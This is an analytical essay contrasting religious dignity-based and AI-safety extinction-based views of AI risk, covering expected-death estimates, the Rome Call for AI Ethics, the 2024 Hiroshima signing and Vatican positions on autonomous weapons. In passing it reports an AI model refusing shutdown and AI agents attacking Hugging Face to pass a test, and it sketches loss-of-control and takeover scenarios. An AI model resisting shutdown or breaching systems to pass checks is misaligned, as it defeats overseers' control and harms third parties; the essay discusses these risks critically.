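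### Eighty million expected deaths

Suppose someone gives premise 1 an 80% chance of being true, and gives each of the other three a 50% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance of losing control is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. Losing control would not necessarily kill anyone. If it killed everyone in one case out of ten, the chance of extinction by this route would be 1%.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody has much better ones. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is "nascent", and that even this description is generous. She said that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. But the exercise shows that a person can doubt most of the argument and still arrive at a risk that no airline passenger would accept.

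With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, meaning the average over many worlds that face the same risk. That is about as many people as died in the Second World War. This is why people in the AI safety community put extinction first even when they think it unlikely. Even a small reduction in the risk, from 1% to 0.9%, would save 8 million expected lives.

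The figure of 80 million deaths is an average. Nobody dies in 99 of every 100 of those worlds, and everybody dies in the other one. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants. The figure is much too low if future generations count, but not if we owe nothing to people who may never exist.

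In the sum, lives saved can also offset lives lost. Suppose the same AI system, in the 99 worlds where it does no harm, would cure diseases and prevent 100 million early deaths. The expected number of lives saved would be 99 million, against 80 million lost, so someone who went by the sum alone would have to switch the system on.

A person who starts from dignity can refuse to let a company risk people's lives without weighing the risks against the benefits. If nobody may trade one person's worth against other goods, then benefits to some people, however large, do not entitle a company to risk the lives of others who never agreed to it.

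Dignity works less well as a limit on risks than on deliberate acts. Every driver creates a tiny chance of killing a stranger, but hardly anyone thinks driving violates the stranger's dignity. A defender of dignity therefore has to say which risks people may impose on one another. Reasonable tests are whether the people exposed have agreed, whether they share in the benefits, and whether anyone could stop the activity in time. The race to build superintelligence does badly on all three, but the size of the risk also matters. If the chance of extinction were one in a trillion, the objection from dignity would lose most of its force, so it still depends on estimates of that chance, which Cotra finds very poor.

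Sums and limits also fail in opposite ways when the stakes are extreme. Cutting the risk of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point saves 800,000 lives in expectation, and someone who relied only on such sums could use that to justify jailing innocent researchers or reading everyone's messages. Someone who never broke a limit could have to let humanity die out. German judges refused to let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner and kill its passengers to save people on the ground, but many philosophers would give up that limit if all of humanity were on the ground. Catholic moral teaching does not allow this, because it holds that some acts are wrong whatever they prevent.

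In practice few people reason in only one of these ways. Catholics weigh consequences when they ask whether a war would do more harm than good. Benton objects that companies will "impose" a risk on society, which is as much about permission as about how many people might die. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, quoted in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025), called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition is about consent, which a calculation of expected deaths would not require.

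### Two invented cases

In one hypothetical future, machines run the governments, courts, farms and armies by 2100. Everyone has food, medicine and a comfortable home, and wars have stopped. People still hold elections, but no vote, strike or protest can change anything the machines decide.

Someone who thinks in terms of dignity would object that adults under the machines' rule live like well-kept pets, with no responsibility for the world they share. In the Vatican's terms, they keep their ontological dignity but live in conditions that contradict it. Someone who counts only deaths would see nothing wrong, and might point out that extinction has become less likely than it is today. This is one reason the AI safety community speaks of existential risk as well as extinction. By that wider standard, the machines' rule is a catastrophe because humanity can never recover from it.

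Suppose people voted for this arrangement, and the machines do exactly what the voters asked and would hand back power on request. Then nobody has lost control, and alignment has succeeded. Many safety researchers would be satisfied, or at least relieved. Francis's objection in his message to Hiroshima would still apply, because people would have given machines decisions that he thought human beings ought to make. His defenders would then have to answer a mother whose child is alive because the machines run hospitals better than any minister did. They could say that she may use the machines' medicine and still want a say in how people live, but they could not promise her that hospitals would be as good under human rule.

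In the second case, an AI system kills everyone on Earth one night in their sleep, and nobody feels pain or fear. To a person worried about extinction, the lack of pain makes almost no difference, because humanity has still ended, along with everything that later generations might have done.

A defender of dignity would see human extinction caused by AI as eight billion killings. A nurse who painlessly kills a sleeping patient without his consent has still murdered him, and a painless extinction would wrong every person on Earth in the same way. Ontological dignity would survive even this, but whoever caused the deaths would have treated everyone as if they had none. The Vatican holds that machines cannot be morally responsible, so the blame would fall on the people who knowingly risked others' lives by building the system. Extinction of this kind would therefore violate dignity as completely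 as anything could. The dignity framing differs from the extinction framing in that killing even one person is already forbidden and the number of deaths is secondary.

The agreement between the two framings depends on somebody being killed. If people grew so comfortable that they freely chose to stop having children, and the last person died contented of old age, humanity would still be extinct. But it is hard to say whose dignity anyone would have violated, because nobody was killed and the children who were never born do not exist to be wronged. A religious person may still feel that something has gone terribly wrong, and would probably explain this by saying that life is a gift to hand on, or that people have a duty to look after what God made.

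### Providence, hope and the end of the world

Many religious people already have beliefs about how the world will end, and these affect how they hear warnings about AI. *Antiqua et Nova* raises "existential risk" in its discussion of war, and Leo's encyclical does not discuss superintelligence, so other texts are more useful here.

Belief in providence, the idea that God guides history, could lead Christians to dismiss warnings of human extinction. In Genesis, God promises Noah never again to destroy every living creature by a flood. Christians profess in the creeds that Christ will return to judge the living and the dead, and Paul writes of believers who will still be alive when Christ returns. A Christian could conclude that humanity cannot die out before then.

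Even if this is right, a disaster could still leave only a few thousand survivors, or machines could rule permanently. The Bible also does not treat trust in God as a reason to be careless. When the devil invites Jesus to jump from the top of the temple and let angels catch him, Jesus answers that people should not put God to the test. A saying attributed to Muhammad similarly advises people to tie up their camel and then trust in God.

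Theologians had this argument over nuclear weapons. Gordon Kaufman, a Protestant theologian at Harvard, argued in the 1980s that nuclear war would be a human act with no divine purpose behind it, and that the traditional belief that God controls history could weaken people's sense of responsibility. He wanted Christians to rethink their idea of God, but most churches did not go that far. The US Catholic bishops kept the traditional belief and still wrote in 1983 that theirs was the first generation since Genesis with the power to virtually destroy God's creation. Their letter is good evidence that a person can believe in providence and take extinction seriously.

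Stewardship, the duty to look after a world that belongs to God, points more directly towards caution. Francis relied on it in *Laudato Si'*, writing that "doomsday predictions can no longer be met with irony or disdain". He was writing about the environment, but a steward who may not ruin the soil for later generations surely may not risk preventing those generations from existing. Stewardship also covers extinction through childlessness better than dignity does, because people can fail in their duty to care for what they have received without wronging any particular person.

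Hope is harder to apply. In his 2007 encyclical *Spe Salvi*, Pope Benedict XVI criticised modern people for putting their faith in progress, and said that humans cannot build the Kingdom of God by their own efforts. A reader of Benedict has reason to distrust anyone who promises that superintelligence will end disease and death, but might also find the AI safety community too desperate, since Christians hope for more than the survival of the species. Other Catholics give human effort a larger role. Molhoek and Peters quote Levi Checketts, who wrote in an essay on automation that Catholics should be "co-constructing the kingdom of God". Both groups could want AI companies to slow down, but they would not be equally frightened if the companies refused.

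Hindu and Buddhist traditions often describe worlds that arise and pass away over immense ages. On that view, human extinction would not be the end of everything, but someone committed to non-harm would still have strong reason to prevent it.

Some theologians distrust the warnings because they sound religious. Molhoek and Peters cite William Grassie, who called the movement around the Singularity, the moment when AI becomes superintelligent, "a kind of secular religion" with its own messiah and end times. There is a resemblance, since both enthusiasts and pessimists expect a being of enormous power to arrive within their lifetimes and change everything. But Grassie was mainly attacking people who look forward to the Singularity, and a prediction that resembles a myth can still be true. Tests such as AISI's are the way to find out whether people can correct an AI system. Molhoek and Peters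 also observe that a global takeover by AI sounded like fantasy three decades ago and now looks realistic to experts.

Beliefs about the end times can also turn a person against the people giving the warning. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Ted Peters calls a "Christian apocalypticist" in an article for Patheos, fears helping the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end. Thiel said in a 2025 interview that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about existential risk and promising safety. He sees a world government strong enough to stop dangerous AI as a greater danger than the AI itself. His worry about tyranny is reasonable, and someone who cares about dignity should share it. But it is a weak argument about AI, because a tyrant could exploit a warning just as easily whether or not it was true.

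Peters himself takes the danger seriously. He names the fears that superintelligence will make humanity extinct and that bad actors will use AI to dominate the world. In the same article, he cites reports that OpenAI's o3 model had refused to shut down, and asks whether a self might be emerging. The argument that humans could lose control of AI doesn't depend on AI having a self. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and they would have been no less dangerous if they had no self.

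Sin is a more useful idea than selfhood for explaining how people could cause an extinction that none of them wants. Molhoek and Peters quote the theologian and computer scientist Noreen Herzfeld on "cold evil", the harm that comes from what organisations do together and from what people fail to do. Herzfeld was writing about computers' energy use, but her phrase fits an AI race at least as well, because each company can truthfully say that it wants humanity to survive and that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

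Molhoek and Peters also compare today's forecasters with the prophets of ancient Israel, who tied hope for the future to how people behaved in the present. In the book of Jonah, probably the best example, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They change their ways, God spares them, and Jonah is angry that his prediction did not come true.

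## The Rome Call for AI Ethics and the 2024 signing in Hiroshima

In July 2024, religious leaders met in Hiroshima, which an atomic bomb had destroyed in 1945, and signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The city was an obvious place to give a warning like Jonah's to Nineveh, but most of them talked about what AI could do for peace. The pledge contains nothing about extinction. It dates from February 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

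### What the first signatories agreed

Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the Pontifical Academy for Life, signed the Call in Rome on 28 February 2020. Four others signed with him: Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, the head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization; and Paola Pisano, Italy's innovation minister. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) says the Academy issued the text. Religion News Service's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024) adds that the Academy drafted it with the Italian government, in collaboration with technology companies. Some of the companies the pledge was meant to guide were therefore involved from the beginning.

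The full text of the Rome Call, reprinted in Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), has three parts, on ethics, education and rights. Its starting point is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and its aim is for AI to serve every human being and the planet. Under the Call, people should know when they are dealing with a machine, schools should teach about AI, and older people should still have offline services as other services move online. The Call also includes a "duty of explanation", under which a system should be able to give people the logic behind a decision, such as the refusal of a loan, and its purpose.

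The signatories called their approach "algorethics", meaning that developers should build ethics into an algorithm from the start of its design. Father Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advised Pope Francis on AI, said at a Vatican ceremony in 2023 that algorithms work with numerical values and ethics with moral ones, so people need a language that translates moral values into something a machine can compute. This is close to what AI safety researchers call alignment. But those researchers also worry about what happens if the translation goes wrong in a system that nobody can correct, which the Call does not address.

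The Call ends with six principles. At Hiroshima, Benanti presented a short supplement that applied each principle to generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video). The table draws on the Call and on Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*.

| Principle | Rome Call (2020) | Hiroshima Addendum (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Everyone must be able to understand AI systems | Users must be able to recognise machine-made content immediately |
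| Inclusion | Systems must consider everyone's needs and discriminate against nobody | Tools must respect different cultures, traditions and languages |
| Responsibility ("accountability" in 2024) | Someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does | New standards should certify the source of digital content and let people trace its history |
| Impartiality | Systems must not follow or create biases | Generated content must not perpetuate or amplify biases |
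| Reliability | Systems must work reliably | Reliability and robustness need special attention because of the effects on society |
| Security and privacy | Systems must be secure and respect users' privacy | The same, "in the face of the great power of these systems" |

Most of the Rome Call's principles concern how a system treats the person using it or the person it judges. Reliability and security could apply more broadly. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers to pass a test is neither reliable nor secure, so a signatory who took those two principles seriously would have to care about loss of control. But the principles don't help signatories decide whether a system is too dangerous to build.

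The Call's principles leave the same gap on weapons. An army could build an autonomous weapon that was explainable, accurate, unbiased and hard to hack, with a named officer responsible for it, and claim to satisfy most of them. The ethics section gives a stronger basis for objecting, because the signatories agreed there that AI must "serve and protect human beings", but most governments would say that their weapons do protect people. The 2020 text does not mention weapons, which Francis and the participants at Hiroshima brought in later. *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, an unsigned web page from Vatican City AI, nevertheless credits the Call with raising the question of lethal autonomous weapons.

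### The Jewish and Muslim signing

On 10 January 2023, Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Call at the Vatican, according to the FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023). Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz came from the Chief Rabbinate of Israel. Sheikh Al Mahfoudh Bin Bayyah represented the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, an organisation of Islamic scholars, on behalf of its president, Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah.

Weisz used both framings in one sentence. He praised AI as a product of human wisdom, for which Jews should bless God. But he said that without moral guidance from the Creator there was a danger to "the uniqueness and vocation of the human person", and added that an "existential danger is posed to humanity in general". He said this more than four months before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. He may have meant that humanity would lose its moral direction rather than that everyone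 would die, as he did not describe a machine escaping control.

In a video message, Bin Bayyah called for ethical frameworks that preserve "the dignity and nobility of man" and protect human life. Francis received the delegation and said, as an example, that nobody should leave the fate of an asylum seeker to an algorithm.

Paglia announced that leaders of Eastern religions would sign in Japan that July, but they did not sign until a year later. In the meantime, Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, signed for the Church of England on 30 April 2024, according to Light of Truth, an Indian Christian publication.

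### Two days in Hiroshima

Four organisations held the Hiroshima meeting on 9 and 10 July 2024: the Pontifical Academy for Life, Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, and the Chief Rabbinate of Israel's commission for interfaith relations. More than 150 people from 13 countries took part. Father Andrea Ciucci, who helped coordinate the event, told Religion News Service that getting Muslims and Jews to sit at the same table was not easy. The war in Gaza was then in its tenth month. He said that religious leaders who tried to debate theology would "never get out of it alive", but that they could all do something for the good of humanity.

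The first day was a conference, with sessions on science, technology and governance after the organisers' speeches and Benanti's talk. Speakers included a peace researcher, a theoretical physicist, executives from Microsoft, IBM and Cisco, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, and a legal adviser at Mexico's Supreme Court. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, sent a video message.

The organisers planned to open the second day with testimony from an atomic bomb survivor. Participants were then to walk to the Peace Memorial Park, lay wreaths at the cenotaph for the victims, and pass the Peace Light and the statue of the children of the bomb on their way to the ceremony. A flute quartet from a local music university would play, and a member of each religion would make a brief statement. AFP's *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* (2024) describes a moment's silence in front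 of the ruined dome that serves as a memorial to the 140,000 dead.

The Vatican counted eleven world religions and sixteen new signatories. According to Religions for Peace Japan's *岸田首相と面会し、「平和のためのＡＩ倫理」国際会合の実施を報告* (2024), a press release about a later meeting with Kishida, the sixteen people signed for eleven religions and two universities. One of the universities was probably Yeshiva University in New York, since its *Multifaith alliance of global religious and technology leaders signals commitment* (2024) had announced that its president, Rabbi Ari Berman, was travelling to Hiroshima to sign.

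The organisers' lists of traditions differ slightly. The Holy See Press Office named Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith among the religions new to the Call. The Japanese version left out Zoroastrianism and added Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism. Both also mentioned Christians, Jews and Muslims, so together they name ten traditions, and both used "many other" for the rest. AFP identified some of the people, including the president of the World Fellowship of Buddhists, leaders of Shinto sects, the secretary general of the Bahá'í International Community, and Bhai Sahib Bhai Mohinder Singh, who chairs the Sikh organisation Guru Nanak Nishkam Sewak Jatha. Singh told the ceremony that AI should never "exploit or destroy God's creation".

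These signatures don't support the organisers' claim that the Call now represents most people on the planet. The organisers based that claim on the Pew Research Center's estimate that 85% of the world's people identify with a religion. But a Buddhist in Sri Lanka never authorised the World Fellowship of Buddhists to sign anything about AI, and most Catholics have probably never heard of the Rome Call. The signatures do show that leaders from very different traditions found nothing in the six principles that they had to reject.

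It is less clear whether the meeting adopted the Addendum. The Vatican said beforehand that the text would become "an integral part" of the Rome Call, and Religions for Peace Japan later published it alongside the Call. According to the press releases, Benanti presented the Addendum, but they mention a unanimous adoption only for a third document, the Hiroshima Appeal. The Addendum therefore looks like an official companion to the Call that the sixteen signatories did not vote on separately.

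The Hiroshima Addendum on Generative AI is mainly concerned with truth. It mentions false news during the COVID-19 pandemic and recent elections, and calls for a reliable way to trace where an image, video or recording came from. It describes the governance of generative AI as "an ongoing and iterative process", which is sensible for fake videos, since a society can correct its rules after fake videos disrupt an election.

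### What the bomb was supposed to teach

The nuclear comparison can support very different lessons about AI, but Kazumi Matsui, the mayor of Hiroshima, drew almost none in his letter of welcome. Matsui (2024) expected the location to bring the event wider coverage and invited his guests to share in the "Will of Hiroshima", which means overcoming hatred and hoping for the coexistence of all humanity.

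According to Ichikawa (2024), in *Religious Leaders, Academic Experts, and Tech Leaders Discuss AI Ethics for Peace*, Brad Smith argued that every technology can be a tool or a weapon. He said that people used atomic energy first as a weapon and only later as a tool, whereas they have started using AI as a tool and now have to stop it from becoming a weapon. Smith worried about malicious people who were already using AI to mislead voters, commit fraud and make fake intimate images of women. The only "existential threat" in Ichikawa's summary of Smith's goals is climate change, which AI could help address.

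Smith's account leaves out the possibility that AI could become dangerous while everyone still regards it as a tool. An atomic bomb does nothing until someone decides to drop it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so while taking a test, and nobody had decided to use them against that company. If the lesson of Hiroshima is that people should keep a technology out of the wrong hands, it applies poorly to a system that causes harm while its own makers are using it.

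The speakers from religious organisations were even more hopeful. Paglia called AI "a great tool with unlimited possibilities of application". Weisz, who had spoken of existential danger eighteen months earlier, said in Hiroshima that AI "strengthens our faith in God" and could advance medical research and education. Religion News Service concluded that participants had emphasised AI's possible contribution to ethics and peace rather than its "potential apocalyptic threat". Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, explained this emphasis by saying that "the people of Hiroshima turned the narrative around" and that the signatories hoped to do the same for AI.

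Hiroshima did become a centre of the peace movement, as Rossi says, but its people could do this because some of them survived. The survivor who was to speak on the second morning belonged to a generation that had seen the disaster, rebuilt the city and spent decades telling others about it. Nobody could do that after human extinction. For someone in the AI safety community, Hiroshima would be a better argument for acting before the first disaster.

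The closing document, Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace Hiroshima Appeal*, is much darker than the speeches. It recalls that "a leading-edge technology" killed a great many innocent people when armies used it, and describes AI as today's leading-edge technology. It mentions AI-enabled drones attacking without human judgement and "a real danger" that governments will leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI. The participants asked for an immediate end to all armed conflicts, the total abolition of nuclear weapons, and a commitment that nobody would use AI to harm or destroy life.

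This comes closer to the extinction framing than anything in the Rome Call, since a nuclear war started by a machine could kill a large part of humanity. The participants also mentioned "the sustainability of the human race", alongside human dignity, among the aims of the Call. But they explained the danger in terms of war, in which people reach for the newest technology and hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. They supported the Appeal with the negative form of the Golden Rule, "do not do to others what you would not want for yourself". As a rule for how people treat one another, it counts strongly against a government that lets software launch missiles, but less obviously against a laboratory that sincerely expects its superintelligence to cure cancer.

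### Who checks, and who gets the credit

Signing the Call commits an organisation to little, despite the gravity of the Hiroshima setting. The RenAIssance Foundation, which Francis established in 2021 and which promotes the Call, sets out the terms in *Join Us*. Signatories must make "concrete commitments" to apply the principles, promote them in their field and among partners, report on what they have done, and publicise the Call. Candidates should not have policies or actions incompatible with the principles. In return, signatories join a network and appear on the Foundation's website.

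Signatories therefore undergo some screening before they join and have a duty to report afterwards. The terms name no deadline, no inspector, and no penalty for a signatory that breaks its word. In its 2023 press release, the FAO said that the Call "binds its signatories", which can only be true in a moral sense.

The practical meaning of a signature depends on who signs. The Canadian Council of Churches' *Rome Call for AI Ethics* is admirably specific about what its signatory promised. A science and faith group within the Council, which had already co-hosted a webinar, joined in October 2024 and promised to keep reflecting on AI, educate member churches, and persuade partner organisations to consider signing. The group can do all of this, but doing so does not change any AI system, because churches do not build them.

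Companies build AI systems, and they also sell them. On the day of the Hiroshima ceremony, IBM (2024) announced that it had "reaffirmed its leadership and commitment" to the Call, then described its commercial AI platform watsonx and its Granite models. IBM had set up its own AI principles and ethics board in 2018, so it could sign in 2020 without changing much.

In 2019, before the Rome Call existed, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had served on the European Union's expert group on AI, complained of "ethics washing", in which companies cultivate ethical debates to buy time and put off effective regulation. The same year the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued that principles will do less for AI developers than for doctors, because developers mostly lack a shared aim like the patient's health, long-tested ways of turning principles into practice, and licensing bodies that can end a career.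 Both criticisms fit the Call, although neither man was writing about the Vatican. A religious partner may make ethics washing worse, since a company gains more from being photographed with the Pope than with a trade association.

Facial recognition, which the signatories singled out in 2020 as needing new regulation, shows how hard it is to tell what a pledge has achieved. That June, less than four months after signing, IBM told the US Congress that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Its letter was about policing and racial justice and came weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd, so it is weak evidence of the Call's influence. In 2023 journalists, rather than anyone at the Rome Call, reported that IBM had agreed to build a biometric system with facial matching for the British government. IBM denied that this broke its promise.

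Defenders of the Call have several replies. Rossi told Religion News Service that corporate customers increasingly ask for assurance that AI will not discriminate or invade privacy, which gives companies a commercial reason to take the pledge seriously. The first signatories wrote that legal regulation was in some cases "absolutely indispensable", so it is unfair to cite the Call as an argument against laws. A voluntary pledge can also bring in organisations from countries that would never agree on a treaty.

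These replies are reasonable, but customers can only reward good behaviour they can see, so much depends on whether outsiders can read and compare what the signatories report. The same complaint applies to the 2023 extinction statement, whose signatories gained a reputation for seriousness without having to report anything. Companies that sign the Rome Call commit to more than those signatories did, at least on paper.

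### The Call in 2025 and 2026

Companies have continued to join, including the chipmaker Qualcomm in June 2025 and the software company Salesforce in October. In the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, Paglia's successor, said the task was to translate ethics into practice rather than state abstract principles. He also said the signing was of "extraordinary value", although Salesforce had not yet done anything under the Call. The other technology companies named in the press release were Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm. It did not list OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, whose heads signed the extinction statement, so the Call has had little direct influence on the companies most likely to build superintelligence.

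Between October 2025 and January 2026, the RenAIssance Foundation added smaller signatories to the Rome Call, including a Catholic girls' school in Dallas, an online learning institute and a Shia Muslim association.

Much of the recent activity has been about peace and education. According to RenAIssance Foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026), the Foundation signed a three-year agreement with the UN-mandated University for Peace, in force since February 2026, and Ciucci announced a master's programme on AI, peace and interreligious dialogue. On 16 November the Academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace agreed to cooperate more closely on AI ethics.

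Religions for Peace's *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026), prepared for a council meeting in Mauritius in June 2026, also included all six Rome Call principles, without the pledge, in a briefing on AI in war. They appeared next to Leo XIV's demand that people "disarm" AI. A month later, Nobel laureates and scholars signed a "Rome Declaration", separate from the Rome Call, against both the nuclear and the AI arms race (Adibuah, 2026, *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*).

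Leo has created a Vatican commission on AI with seven main members, including the Academy and the departments for doctrine, culture and communication, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026). On 30 October 2026, Leo told AI researchers at the Vatican that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that would put ethical principles for AI into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). The Rome Call, by then more than six years old, still relied on its signatories to report on themselves.

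## Weapons and human control over killing

The Vatican has gone beyond voluntary pledges on weapons and asked governments for binding international law. The Holy See, the pope's government, takes part in diplomacy much as a state does. In November 2013, its representative in Geneva delivered the *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013) to the member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty from the early 1980s that restricts land mines and other weapons dangerous to civilians. For more than a decade, Holy See diplomats have urged these countries to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

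Weapons are also where the dignity and extinction framings are closest. Most arguments about AI need several steps to connect a computer program to a death, but an autonomous weapon is meant to kill. People who start from dignity are concerned that a calculation ends a person's life, while those who start from extinction are concerned that machines can kill without human permission. Both groups ask for human control, but over different things.

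### The popes' case for a ban

Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." The Vatican quotes him in *Antiqua et Nova*, reasoning that autonomous weapons lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision-making".

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. INFOVATICANA's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the Holy See argued in a working paper of November 2026 that applying these rules takes virtues only human beings have. Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) quotes its diplomats as writing that machines "can make only calculations", whereas moral judgement also involves conscience and "recognizing others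 as people". Suppose a commander wants to destroy a bridge and a family lives beside it. A program can weigh the family's lives against the bridge only if someone who never saw the family has already decided how many lives a bridge is worth.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might respect the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a machine feels no fear or anger and need not shoot first to save itself. If he is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and a defender of dignity would have to accept that. The Vatican's best reply is the warning in *Antiqua et Nova* that autonomous weapons make war "more viable" and so undermine the principle that it should be a last resort. In February 2026, a Vatican diplomat asked for an immediate moratorium and said that these weapons lower the threshold for conflict, as Altieri (2026) reported in *Holy See renews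 call for moratorium on AI weapons development*. Autonomous weapons could therefore reduce civilian deaths in each battle but lead to more battles, and nobody knows how large either effect would be. The argument that a human being must answer for every killing doesn't depend on the size of these effects, which makes it sturdier but also means that no evidence about lives saved could overturn it.

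In paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV set out three criteria for AI in war: somebody must be responsible for the use of force, people must have time to judge, and civilians must be protected. He also required traceable decisions, human control, and an international framework. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes his statement that the choice to use lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

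Time for judgement is the hardest of these to meet, because an army can keep a person in the process without giving them time to think. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had misidentified the aircraft as a missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each human target proposed by a program called Lavender. The Israeli army replied that its analysts had to check every target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, the practice would fail Leo's test even though a person approved each killing. Leo also demands that decisions be traceable, and a proper record would show how long staff spent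 on each target.

It is less clear how much killing the popes object to. INFOVATICANA reports that Cardinal Michael Czerny, speaking in Sofia in the week of the Geneva conference, said Leo regards just war theory, the traditional Christian account of when force is permissible, as outdated. If hardly any war can be just, killing in war is usually wrong even when a human decides to do it, and a ban on autonomous weapons would remove only one of many wrongful ways to kill. The Holy See's diplomats stayed out of this debate. They relied on humanitarian law, which applies to both sides in any war, and did not dispute armed self-defence.

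### The "existential risk" passage

Catholic leaders already speak about survival when they discuss nuclear weapons. Leo discusses these weapons in paragraph 194 of the encyclical, shortly before his criteria for AI. In July 2024, the Holy See's ambassador in Geneva told a Non-Proliferation Treaty meeting that nuclear weapons pose an "existential threat", according to Pax Christi USA's *Holy See issues new statement at the second PrepCom* (2024). The Vatican also promoted the Rome Declaration of July 2026, which aims to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, according to INFOVATICANA's *El Vaticano impulsa una declaración internacional* (2026).

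Supporters of both framings can cite Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. He was right, as sunlight on clouds had triggered the false alarm. A Catholic diplomat would say that Petrov exercised a judgement no calculation can replace. A safety researcher would be just as grateful to him, but might see him as a backup for a faulty sensor and would accept a better backup if anyone could build one.

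*Antiqua et Nova* extends the fear for humanity's survival to AI in paragraph 101. Its argument starts from weapons, though it is easy to misread as a warning about superintelligence. It says that only a "small step" separates machines that kill precisely on their own from machines that could destroy on a large scale, and reports that "some AI researchers" therefore believe "such technology" poses an "existential risk". They fear it might "act" in a way that endangers the survival of "entire regions or even of humanity itself".

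"Such technology" therefore means autonomous weapons and their more destructive successors. The note discusses AGI elsewhere, first in paragraph 9, on what AI is, and again from paragraph 104, on the danger that people might make AI a substitute for God. The Vatican also uses "existential risk" more loosely than safety researchers do, since it includes the loss of a region, which humanity could survive. It attributes the idea to researchers, then adds its own judgment that the danger deserves serious attention.

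Still, paragraph 101 is closer to the extinction framing than a warning about misuse would be, because the machines themselves might "act". Paragraph 102 returns to malicious people. Paragraph 103 combines the two framings by calling for opposition to technology that inherently threatens "human life and dignity", in order to stop humanity "spiraling into self-destruction".

The claim of a "small step" is the weakest part of the passage. A drone that recognises a tank in a field is far from a machine that could destroy a region, let alone humanity. Armies could get much closer to that destructive power by building millions of drones, or by giving software authority over nuclear weapons they already have. But either would be a large decision, and the Vatican does not explain why such a decision should follow easily from building a precise drone.

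### How safety researchers get from drones to catastrophe

AI safety researchers have tried to supply the missing steps, beginning with errors. Soldiers usually make different mistakes at different times, but ten thousand copies of one program share the same flaw. Unusual sunlight or an enemy's trick could therefore make all of them fire at the wrong people before anyone learns of the first mistake.

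Two such systems could also react to each other. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9%, though most of the loss was recovered within the hour. A five-second halt in one market helped stop the fall. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, warned in *Army of None* (2018) of a "flash war" that would start in the same way. Nobody has the authority to halt two armies as an exchange can halt trading. The Holy See's November 2026 paper also warned that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions could trigger a rapid and uncontrollable escalation", according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

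Proliferation was the main theme of an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in 2015. The AI researchers who signed it predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they need no rare materials and would soon be cheap enough for terrorists and warlords. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has added that an autonomous weapon needs no operator of its own, so a few people could launch a million of them. The spread of nuclear weapons is much easier to control because inspectors can look for uranium, whereas a software update may be all that separates an autonomous drone from a piloted one.

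The military race is the most direct route to loss of control. A general whose enemy's systems respond in two seconds will see an officer who needs a minute as a weakness. Both sides might prefer to keep their officers but remove them anyway, for fear that the other will do so first. The same fear could lead governments to connect more capable systems to more weapons, with less testing and more secrecy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, argues that leaders might even accept some risk of extinction to avoid certain defeat. Leo's call to "disarm" AI is also aimed at races for dominance. He came close to the paper's argument on the day the Vatican released his encyclical, when he warned of weapons "practically beyond human reach to govern effectively", according to JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons*.

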